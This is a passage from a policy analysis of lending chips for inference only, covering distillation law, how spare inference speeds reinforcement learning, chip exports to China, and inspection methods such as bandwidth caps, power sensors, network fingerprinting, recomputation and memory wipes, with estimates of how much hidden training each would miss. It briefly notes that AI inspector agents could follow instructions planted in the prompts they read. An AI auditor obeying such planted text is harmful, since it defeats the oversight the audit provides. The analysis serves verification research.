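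Copyright gives little help to companies that accuse others of distilling their models. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the US Copyright Office considers that writing a prompt usually doesn't make someone the author of the result. Many of Claude's and GPT's answers therefore have no copyright owner. OpenAI's terms also assign to the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in the output. Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-generated work, but that wouldn't help these companies. When the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2023, it gave the copyright to the person who wrote the prompts, who in a distillation case would be the distiller.

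Even a valid copyright in a model's outputs would cover only their wording. A student model learns mostly how to work through problems, and copyright doesn't protect methods. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both accused others of distilling their models, have also told American courts that training a model on other people's copyrighted text is fair use. A distiller could use the same defense against them.

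Trade secret law may suit the facts better. It allows people to study a product they obtained honestly and work out how it was made, but not to obtain a secret by deception. Ordinary answers are hardly secret, since the company sells them to anyone who pays. The hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because the company takes steps to conceal it. Laws against fraud and unauthorized computer access could apply to the stolen cards and credentials. But these laws mostly concern how someone got the data. If the resulting model is open-weight, no court order can recall copies people have already downloaded.

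The countermeasures in Anthropic's September report are bans, identity checks and technical limits, with no mention of a lawsuit. The provider of an inference-only allocation would start from a stronger legal position, because it would know who had signed the agreement and could cut off the chips if the recipient broke it. But the agreement would have to prohibit not only training on the provider's chips but also training elsewhere on text generated with them.

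## What would the allocation add to a recipient with a small training cluster?

The allocation would mainly add speed. In the case below, a recipient that owns 500 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100) can learn from about six times as many samples per day once it can generate them on the provider's chips. How much this would improve its models is much less certain, and the allocation gives little help with pretraining.

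### 500 chips at home and 10,000 for inference

Suppose the provider gives a recipient with 500 chips another 10,000 H100-equivalents for inference only. The recipient keeps one sample in four, and generation takes 84 percent of the chip time, as in the earlier worked example. Without the allocation, the recipient can use only about 79 chips for training, because the other 421 have to generate samples. With it, all 500 can train, so updates can come 6.3 times as fast.

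At that pace, the trainer needs only about 2,700 of the added chips. If each training chip needs $g$ chips to generate samples for it, then

$$\text{speed-up} = 1 + g, \qquad \text{added chips used} = 500\,g$$

Here $g$ is 5.3. The recipient could use all 10,000 chips only if $g$ were 20, which in this example means keeping one sample in 15.

| Assumption | Generating chips per training chip | Speed-up | Added chips used |
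|---|---|---|---|
| Cassano's estimate for fully optimized software | 0.33 | 1.3 | 170 |
| Every sample kept | 1.3 | 2.3 | 670 |
| One sample in four kept | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2,700 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, without the trainer's idle hours | 10 | 11 | 5,000 |
| One sample in 15 kept | 20 | 21 | 10,000 |

Each speed-up is relative to the recipient using the same method on only its own 500 chips. If the recipient switched from keeping one sample in four to one in 15, it would get better-chosen samples but no more updates per day.

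In the main case, the speed-up grows with the allocation until the trainer is fully busy. An extra 750 chips would make training 2.5 times as fast, but chips beyond 2,700 would add no speed. A provider could therefore cut the allocation from 10,000 chips to 3,000 without slowing this recipient's training. A recipient with 1,900 training chips, however, could keep all 10,000 busy.

These figures assume that the recipient uses its own chips only for reinforcement learning. If half of them had been serving hospitals and ministries, the recipient could move that service to the allocation along with its rollouts, and its training chips would rise from about 40 to 500, nearly 13 times as many. Moving the service alone would double its training capacity, and the recipient would be using the allocation as the provider intended.

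### Faster updates or larger batches

The recipient can't simply turn six times as many samples into six times as many updates. Each rollout takes as long to generate as before, so the workers must have about six times as many in progress at once. By Dong and colleagues' formula, this makes the samples staler unless the batches grow too. In their run with 120 rollouts in progress, average staleness would rise from about 1.3 updates to 5. In their stalest run, it would rise from 3.6 to more than 15, past the limit of 11 at which ECHO-2's training diverged.

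The alternative is to make the batches larger. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that training with larger batches was slower at first but produced better models in the end. They also let the trainer get up to eight updates ahead of the workers, which worked best of the limits they tried.

The allocation would save more time on larger runs. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 H800-hours for the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. A recipient with 500 chips could do that alone in about eight days. The allocation would cut this to a little over one day, which would hardly matter. A run 100 times as large would take 2.3 years alone and a little over four months with the allocation. Leading labs have been moving toward larger runs. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used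 more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, its first reasoning model.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord argued that the returns on scaling up reinforcement learning are poor. His evidence comes mostly from charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME problems, letting a model reason for 100 times as long raised its score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

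On Ord's slope, a 6.3-fold increase adds about 12 percentage points in the middle of the range. The recipient could get the same improvement without any training by using the allocation to let the model reason 2.5 times as long, but it would need the extra compute every time it used the model.

Ord's estimate rests on one company's models and mostly on one type of test. Comparisons between successive models also mix the effect of reinforcement learning with changes to the base model and the training method. The more important objection here is that later models may not need such long reasoning. A developer can use expert iteration to train the next model to reach the same answers with less reasoning, and the allocation would supply the inference for that.

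Ord also explains why the early gains seemed to take so little compute. Labs started with very little reinforcement learning, so they could multiply it many times before it added much to the total compute used for training. A recipient that downloads an open-weight reasoning model gets those gains without repeating that training, but further gains from its own training are harder to achieve.

Khatri and colleagues studied the returns more directly, using over 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved:

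$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling and $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the score rises. With the recommended recipe, ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half.

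The allocation's benefit therefore depends on how far the recipient could get alone. With $B$ at 2, about the value fitted for ScaleRL, a recipient that could achieve half the possible gain alone would reach 98 percent of it with 6.3 times the compute. The same increase would take a recipient that could already achieve 90 percent to only 99.7 percent.

Other changes raise the ceiling itself. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it, and calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Longer answers and larger models both need more inference, so the allocation would make both more practical, though the trainer's work would also grow.

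Ord's straight line may be the middle of Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve, where the curve looks straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and could often barely tell the fits apart. When they continued the runs to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly along the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. A recipient would have the same difficulty predicting the value of a longer run from its early results.

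### More attempts at each problem

The recipient could also use its spare inference to make more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 H200-hours on how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts:

$$\text{rollouts} = \text{problems per batch} \times \text{attempts per problem} \times \text{updates}$$

The best number of attempts rose with the budget up to a limit. With 6,000 fairly easy problems, the limit was 512, and trying up to 2,048 brought no improvement. With only 500 problems, the limit was 256, and at 512 the model overfitted, learning the training problems at the expense of new ones. The recipient's supply of good problems therefore limits how many attempts are worth making.

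Extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare solutions on hard ones. The best number of attempts was smaller for hard problems, because many remained unsolved however often the model tried, and the compute was better used for more updates from the problems it sometimes solved.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 rollouts per problem with 64. With 64, the model learned more from each problem, but not more per arithmetic operation. These results don't transfer directly to a recipient with few training chips, because the trainer in the study learned from every rollout, so more rollouts meant more training work.

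Discarding most of the rollouts avoids the extra training. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generated a large group of rollouts for each problem and trained on the subset whose scores varied most. When answers are either right or wrong, that means keeping equal numbers of each where possible. Across six set-ups with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, this method matched the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times as fast. Keeping only the highest-scoring rollouts worked less well, since the model also learns from its mistakes.

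Their tests suggest that using all 10,000 chips might be worthwhile. They recommend keeping between a quarter and a half of the rollouts, but keeping 4 of 64, or about one in 15, still worked. Results got worse beyond 128 rollouts, partly because generating them on a single GPU took so long and partly because additional rollouts added less and less variety. The allocation would solve the first problem but not the second.

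The benefit should be greatest on hard problems, where a small group of rollouts often contains no right answer. If the recipient generated 60 rollouts per problem and kept four for training, it would more often have a right answer to train on, without adding to the training cluster's workload.

A recipient with a small training cluster might not need an allocation to train small models. Liu and colleagues ran BroRL, which makes 512 attempts per problem, on 64 H100s. The added chips matter more for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, where each attempt takes far more compute.

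### What 500 chips still cannot do

The recipient still couldn't pretrain a frontier model in any useful time. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 500 H100s perform about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations a year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the training compute of several well-known models, which gives these times:

| Model | Training operations | Time on 500 H100s | Time on 10,500 H100s |
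|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 6 months | 9 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 6 years | 3.5 months |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 11 years | 6 months |

The last column shows what the recipient loses by being limited to inference on the allocation. If it could train on all its chips, it could match the estimated compute behind GPT-5, a 2025 model, in half a year. Synthetic text generated on the allocation might make pretraining more efficient, but leading developers also use synthetic text, so it wouldn't close the gap with them.

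Open weights let the recipient skip this step. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on a downloaded trillion-parameter model. Training a model of that size takes 16 terabytes of memory before activations, at the usual 16 bytes per weight. That fits on 200 H100s, so a cluster of 500 could hold it. If the recipient worked alone and permanently set aside 79 of its 500 chips for training, those chips couldn't hold even Llama 3.1 405B. It could get around this by switching all 500 chips back and forth between generation and training.

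The recipient's results would depend heavily on the quality of the model it downloads. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which changing the pretraining data changed which behaviors reinforcement learning later strengthened. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes pretraining a billion-parameter model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Versions with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after the same amount of it. A recipient that started with a strong open model would therefore benefit from the existing pretraining and also gain more from its own training.

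### Distillation under the proposed limits

Distillation needs so little compute that it would fall below most proposed limits. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban pretraining above $10^{24}$ operations and, as Rahman notes, fine-tuning above $10^{23}$. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's traces took $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations in the earlier example, a fortieth of the fine-tuning limit.

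The draft would also require registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. But a recipient with exactly 16 H100s could generate the traces in two and a half days and then train that student in about four and a half, without needing the allocation or a registered cluster.

At the speed DeepSeek reported for its servers, the allocation's 10,000 chips could generate the whole corpus of traces in about six minutes. Training the student on the recipient's 500 chips would take three and a half hours. The allocation would therefore be most useful for work that needs a lot of inference per training example, such as using a very large teacher or filtering its answers strictly.

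The 500-chip cluster would have to be registered, and a training run on it would reach the limit of $10^{23}$ operations after about six days. If the agreement also counted the rollouts, and the recipient kept one in four of them, the run would reach the limit after two and a half days.

The definition of a cluster matters too. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes a definition that includes chips "networked to perform workloads together". A trainer and the distant workers that feed it would arguably form one cluster, however slow the link between them. It would be harder to argue this for a student model trained later on saved text, because the chips that generate the text never need to be connected to the chips that train the student.

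In April 2026, MIRI also added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Rahman had calculated that a developer could reach $10^{24}$ operations within two years by linking two unregistered 16-chip clusters over the internet, using about $1.6 million of hardware. The new limit targets clusters with unusually large memory, which makes secret pretraining easier. It wouldn't prevent the distillation run, since the 32-billion-parameter student needs only about 512 gigabytes before activations.

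### The H20 as an inference-oriented export

The argument over Nvidia's H20 was about a similar bargain, but the limit was built into the hardware instead of being a condition on its use. Nvidia designed the chip for China to comply with US export controls. It has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed but 20 percent more memory bandwidth, so it is poor at training and good at generating text. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

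Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers using American technology and that a ban would give the market to Huawei. Opponents, including ChinaTalk in its call for a ban, argued that inference had become central to AI progress. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much inference contributes to building stronger models, so both could accept the same description of the chip.

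The worked case suggests that the benefit depends on how many training chips the buyer has. For generating samples, 10,000 H20s could come close to 10,000 H100s as long as memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, but would fall behind when the chips handle many rollouts at once. A buyer with 500 training chips would leave most of the H20s idle. A large Chinese developer with thousands of training chips could use them all, so the opponents' argument was strongest for the companies they worried about most.

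Selling chips also gives the buyer more than lending them does. A buyer could train on its H20s, and 10,000 H20s have the arithmetic capacity of about 1,500 H100s, three times what the recipient in the worked case owns. The seller also can't cut off access later, as the provider of an allocation can.

### Moonshot's release schedule

Moonshot's case gives a rough estimate of what outside computing power is worth to a strong developer. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to people familiar with its plans cited in a Reuters report of November 26, 2026 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

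If that is right, the overseas chips roughly double Moonshot's pace. This is the company's forecast, relayed by anonymous sources, and it doesn't separate training from inference. Moonshot could presumably use the overseas chips for both, so replacing them with an inference-only allocation would probably restore only part of the lost speed. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) repeats a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, but that doesn't show how Moonshot used them either.

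Serving customers competes with training for the same chips. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers in July 2026 because it was short of computing power. With an inference-only allocation, Moonshot could serve customers there and free its own chips for training.

The new US rule on overseas data centers may not cut off this supply completely. According to KIberblick, suppliers need a license if a data center provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. That much computing power is small for Moonshot, but it would be enough to make the 500-chip recipient's training 2.5 times as fast.

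A delay at Moonshot would also affect developers elsewhere. According to KIberblick, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas chips. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is already late, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. A recipient that relies on Chinese open-weight models would have to wait longer for a stronger starting point, and no amount of inference on the older model would fully make up for that.

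## What can inspectors check, and what do the checks miss?

With the right equipment, inspectors could probably detect training on the provider's chips. With better equipment than anyone has yet demonstrated, they could also tell whether the recipient is running models that the provider hasn't approved. But no device attached to those chips can show whether the recipient will train another model on text from an approved model, because the chips do what the recipient declared either way.

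The provider would want to check for three activities: computing gradients on its chips, generating rollouts from a model that the recipient keeps updating, and generating training data from an approved model that never changes.

| Check | Gradients on the cluster | Rollouts from a changing model | Data from an approved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on traffic between servers | Blocks conventional training | Delays new weights, mainly for very large models | No effect |
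| Sensor on the power supply | Detected in a test on one chip | Not tested, and unlikely to work | No effect |
| Network taps and recomputation | Output doesn't match the declaration | Output doesn't match, if new versions need approval | Output matches |
| Memory wipes | Erase training in progress | Erase unapproved weights | No effect |
| Accounting for chip time | Leaves no time for it | Leaves no time for it | Counts as declared work |

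Most of these checks come from plans for treaties between rivals, in which the inspected country runs the data center. A provider that keeps the chips in its own buildings can check their use more easily, because it can load the models itself and see how busy the chips are. The checks matter most if the recipient hosts the chips, or rents whole servers and controls the software on them.

### Limits on traffic between servers

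Only training needs heavy traffic between copies of a model, so capping the traffic between servers should stop training without affecting inference. In the tests on four A100s described earlier, Sarbakysh and Moskvin settled on a cap of 1 megabyte per second. Some of their training runs used 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, so the cap would have slowed those runs by a factor of thousands.

They also looked for legitimate work that might exceed the cap. Generating an image every two seconds came closest, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. Then they tried DiLoCo, a training method that synchronizes the servers rarely, here once every 500 steps. It cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each synchronization still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

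The cap would have to be higher for newer hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 modern chips running DeepSeek's R1 at full speed handles about 1.4 megabytes of text per second. Average use is far lower. Google said in 2025 that it processed 480 trillion tokens a month, and it is thought to have owned roughly 3 million H100-equivalents late that year. That averages about 6,000 tokens per second for every 100 chips, or 12 kilobytes per second at two bytes per token.

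Loading a model also exceeds the cap, so inspectors would need to make an exception for it. One option is to load every model from a server that inspectors trust. The server would first check that the provider has approved the weights.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, and they warn that a bandwidth cap may not stop it. Rollouts are text, so they fit easily under the cap, but new weights take longer to send. At 1 megabyte per second, AuroraRL's 202-megabyte update for an 8-billion-parameter model would arrive in three and a half minutes. An average update for Composer 2 would take six hours, during which its trainer would make 24 to 73 more updates. A strict cap could therefore seriously disrupt rollouts from the largest models while barely affecting small ones.

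The prototype also ran as software on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could falsify the readings. Amodo has built a limiter that runs on separate network processors in each tray of servers, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin take as further evidence that the approach is practical.

### Sensors on the power supply

A cap between servers doesn't prevent a small training run within one of them, but a check tested in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) could. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip, hosted by Amodo, and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of different kinds of work.

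Two earlier studies used examples to teach software to recognize training. Kimpson reports that they reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but that detection fell as low as 43 percent for some disguised training that the software hadn't learned to recognize. Kimpson's software learned only what declared work looks like: reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Anything else sets off an alarm, so the inspector doesn't have to foresee every disguise.

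The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. It detected all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

But the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. The software raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but so short a test can't rule out six per hour on a busy chip. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters. A host with many models would have to record every kind of work it does. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recordings, the software flagged all prompt-reading as undeclared.

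Faulty recordings can also stop the monitor from raising an alarm when it should. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training workloads.

An alarm means only that the chip's work differs from the declaration. Kimpson didn't test rollouts, but a chip generating them processes prompts and produces answers just as it would in ordinary inference, whichever version of the model it holds. Supply current is therefore unlikely to distinguish the two.

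### Network taps and fingerprints

Network taps give inspectors a record of the data entering and leaving a group of chips. An optical splitter copies the light in a fiber to a second device without interrupting the connection. The technology is ordinary; Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. It is harder to give a foreign inspector reliable evidence without revealing the recipient's secrets.

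Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a solution based on hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier for model weights:

1. A device at the data center's outside connection computes hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
2. The recipient keeps the readable record.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the recipient has to produce the data behind them. If anyone has altered the data, its hash no longer matches.
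4. Computers in a sealed facility examine the data and release only a verdict in an agreed format.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Splitters on the outgoing fiber give the recipient a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the recipient can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building. In Cankaya's version, the sealed facility is inside the recipient's data center and contains computers from the recipient, the inspector and a third party. All the computers get the same data and must produce the same verdict before anything leaves the facility.

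The inspector needs surprisingly few samples. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the inspector checks $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of records to check is the same for a cluster of 100 chips or 100,000. But this calculation holds only if the inspector recognizes a false record on seeing it.

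The recipient has to store the record, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second and that the usual transmission format adds about 200 bytes to each token. At that rate, 10,000 chips would send out about 350 terabytes a day, though most of this is repetitive formatting data that should compress well.

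Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say Amodo has built prototypes of physical taps. Cankaya says Amodo is also studying whether splitters work at the speeds of the fastest links inside AI clusters.

The hashes prove that the record hasn't changed since the device made them. They don't show which model wrote the text.

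### Recomputation

Recomputation uses the recorded traffic to check the model. The sealed computers run a sample of recorded prompts through the declared model and compare the results with the recorded answers. They don't have to regenerate the answers, because they can process each recorded answer in one pass and check whether the model would have produced those tokens.

Recomputation therefore takes little compute. Running 3,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each through a model like R1 takes about $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, the equivalent of 20 minutes on one H100 at 40 percent of peak speed.

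The main difficulty is rounding, which can make the same model give slightly different results when the chip adds the same numbers in a different order. Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce the original result exactly if the recipient records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips, and how many requests it processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by imitating the chip's arithmetic in software, but hasn't yet optimized the program for speed.

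Inspectors who can't reproduce an output exactly have to tolerate small mismatches, and undeclared output might go unnoticed among them. Cankaya and colleagues cite an experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in which this unchecked margin was less than 0.5 percent of the information the output could carry.

Rollouts from a changing model should fail the check, because the declared weights didn't generate them. A single update may change the outputs so little that an approximate comparison misses it, but the differences grow as training continues. The check works only if the provider limits how often the recipient can declare new versions, as with the registered weights discussed earlier.

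Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from a memory error or a fault in the inspector's software rather than from cheating, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating it.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility. They let the recipient prove, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a certain output. Cankaya cites a test in which proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took an A100 chip 803 seconds. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take 28 days on one chip, or one day on 28 chips.

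### Checking and wiping memory

A recipient can't run an unapproved model unless the model's weights are in memory. To check that they aren't, the inspector fills the memory with random data, which can't be compressed to make room for anything else. The inspector then requests randomly chosen pieces of the data and times the answers, because a machine that had moved the data to slower storage would take longer to respond. If all the answers arrive in time, the memory contains nothing else, and the recipient can reload the approved model.

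The memory check has to be extremely thorough, because a group of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19.2 terabytes of memory, and a 1-gigabyte model would fit in 0.005 percent of it. Cankaya says that, as far as is known, nobody has yet shown that response times can distinguish one server's memory from another's, but that the servers could be disconnected from each other instead.

Wiping also interrupts service. Cankaya estimates that it takes tens of minutes to fill the working memory of a pod, a unit of a few hundred chips, and hours to fill its storage drives. If a wipe takes 20 minutes, wiping once a day takes up 1.4 percent of the chips' time, and wiping once an hour takes up a third. Amodo has begun testing memory wipes, but Cankaya describes the work as early-stage.

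### Accounting for all the computing time

Inspectors can check traffic and memory for signs of undeclared work, and could also try to show that the chips had no time for it. Scher and Thiergart describe a register of everything the chips do, which inspectors test by re-running some of the work. An allocation of 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared requests need 228,000, the other 12,000 are unexplained, which is as much as 500 chips provide in a day.

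But honest services are rarely that busy. When Gao and colleagues replayed real requests, the chips used less than a fifth of their computing capacity on average. An inspector would therefore have to confirm both that the declared work happened and that the chips did no other work.

Power meters seem a natural way to do this, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work could go unnoticed:

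$$C_{\text{hidden}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

$C_{\text{declared}}$ is the number of declared operations, and $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and the least energy each declared operation might use. $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything else, such as cooling, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The time available on the chip sets a second limit.

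On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. Even if the inspector could confirm the format of the declared work, the formula and the time limit together would allow hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the chip can do in that format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips are faster in some formats than in others. This worst case may not be physically possible, but Kimpson and colleagues found a workload that hid at least 0.41 times what the chip can do. With every additional check they considered, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the maximum hidden work fell to 0.059, or 590 chips' worth in an allocation of 10,000.

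Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a goal of estimating an H100's computing from its power use with at most 10 percent error. This is a realistic development target, but meeting it would still leave a similar gap. A publicly funded institute would design the tests without showing them to the company in advance, and would publish the failures as well as the successes.

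Another option is to keep the spare capacity busy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes sending a chip batches of calculations that it can't shorten, then checking the answers and the time they took. A chip that was secretly doing other work would finish late. These calculations would use electricity, though, and would have to stop quickly whenever real users needed the chip.

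### How strict would the checks have to be?

Three stricter measures might each be enough to make reinforcement learning on the provider's chips impractical with today's methods. No published prototype has reached any of the thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chip time | At least 95% of computing explained | Up to 5.9% of capacity unexplained, with the strictest checks |
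| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | Tens of minutes for each wipe |
| Recomputation | Less than 0.01% of output unchecked | Less than 0.5% |

The 95 percent threshold suits a treaty between rivals. A country might hide 5 percent of its chips from inspectors. If it could also misuse another 5 percent in its known data centers, it would double its secret computing. If inspectors didn't account for the use of chips in those data centers at all, the country could multiply its secret computing by 20.

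For an allocation, the share of computing that inspectors must account for depends on how many chips the recipient owns. If a recipient owns 500 chips and has 10,000 on loan, 5 percent of the loan is another 500 chips, enough to double its training speed. To keep the gain below 10 percent, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of the loaned computing.

The threshold of one memory wipe every five minutes looks stricter than necessary. It assumes that traffic is also capped at about 100 kilobytes per second. At that speed, a 3-gigabyte model takes more than eight hours to arrive, so a wipe every few hours would stop anyone from loading one. Only 30 megabytes can arrive in five minutes. This wide margin provides some protection against better compression, but each wipe takes tens of minutes, so wiping every five minutes isn't feasible.

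The recomputation threshold accounts for a trainer's ability to discard most rollouts. Xu and colleagues kept one rollout in 16, and training still worked. If one part in 200 of the output escaped the check, a recipient might still get enough to learn from, but no published method keeps anywhere near as little as one part in 10,000.

However, a small percentage can still be a lot of unchecked output on a large cluster. At 2,000 tokens per second each, 10,000 chips generate 1.7 trillion tokens a day. If 0.5 percent went unchecked, that would be 8.6 billion tokens a day, and in just over two days the total would exceed the 18.7 billion that the trainer used in Olmo 3's whole reinforcement-learning run. At 0.01 percent, reaching that total would take 108 days. A limit on the total amount of unchecked output would be more meaningful than a limit on its share.

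Exact recomputation has worked for a small model, and Cankaya expects other researchers to publish work soon on filling memory as a way to account for computing. A determined effort could plausibly produce working versions of both methods within months. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. All three thresholds also depend on current training methods, so a method that needs fewer samples or smaller updates would require stricter checks.

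### The problem of purpose

Suppose an education ministry asks an approved open-weight model for eight worked solutions to each of 100,000 mathematics problems. The ministry discards the wrong solutions and publishes the rest as a free study guide. The model would generate 800,000 texts before filtering, as many as DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. If they average 8,000 tokens, 40 of the provider's chips could generate them in a day at the speed DeepSeek reported.

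A university then copies the guide and trains a 32-billion-parameter model on it, using 64 of its own chips. Every check on the provider's chips finds nothing wrong. The traffic is ordinary text, recomputation reproduces the answers exactly, the memory holds only the approved model, and the declared work accounts for all the time used.

The operations on the provider's chips are the same whether or not the ministry planned the training from the start. The ministry may not have known about the training, since the university could have had the idea a year later. More accurate sensors wouldn't help, because the deciding fact is what someone does with the text after it leaves the cluster.

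Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is running approved models for banned purposes, and argues that a system able to detect it could also detect unapproved models and hidden training. The fingerprinting design by Cankaya and colleagues provides evidence of what happened, but someone else has to decide whether it was allowed.

Generating training data is harder to recognize than other banned uses of a model. If someone uses a model to write fraudulent emails or plan a cyberattack, the text often shows it. But a good solution to a mathematics problem looks the same in a textbook and in a training set.

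### Could reading the prompts reveal the purpose?

An inspector could easily find the ministry's study-guide solutions by random sampling, but would see only correct solutions to mathematics problems. These solutions would make up about 0.4 percent of the text that 10,000 busy chips generate in a day, so a random sample of 1,000 passages would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one.

Inspectors can learn more from whole conversations than from single passages. Many attempts at the same problem, comparisons with a known answer, and requests to grade answers against a rubric are all consistent with producing training data. They are also consistent with other work, such as testing a model before using it or running a service that generates several answers and shows the user the most common one.

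Occasionally the evidence is direct, as with SenseTime's alleged use of Claude to monitor its training runs. But a recipient could do that monitoring on its own computers for ordinary reasons, and then the provider's records would contain no such evidence.

Cankaya suggests having AI "inspector agents" read the prompts inside the sealed facility so that no person sees them. He also mentions Agentic Witnessing, a method in which the AI auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Such an agent could look for patterns across millions of requests, which human reviewers couldn't do. But it might make mistakes or follow instructions planted in the text it reads, and Cankaya lists its reliability against a determined opponent as an open problem.

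The loss of privacy would be considerable. Prompts would include patients' symptoms from hospitals, draft policies from ministries, and code from companies. The recipient would have to keep them all for as long as the inspector could ask for a sample, and any leak in that time would expose them. Even without reading any prompts, an inspector could learn about a patient or a negotiation by asking enough yes-or-no questions. The recipient would have to approve the questions in advance and limit their number.

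The provider could reduce the intrusion by reviewing only large batches of similar requests. This would keep most patients' conversations out of the review, but the inspector would still have to guess what a batch was for.

People can reveal activity that checks on the chips miss. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence work among their ways to verify an agreement. These methods need little new technology, and there are potential witnesses because somebody has to collect the text, move it to the training cluster and start the run. How well the methods work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Large reinforcement-learning projects involve many engineers, but a project like the s1 model, which needed only 1,000 examples and seven H100-hours of training, could have very few witnesses.

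## Can AI-generated training data be stopped at the border?

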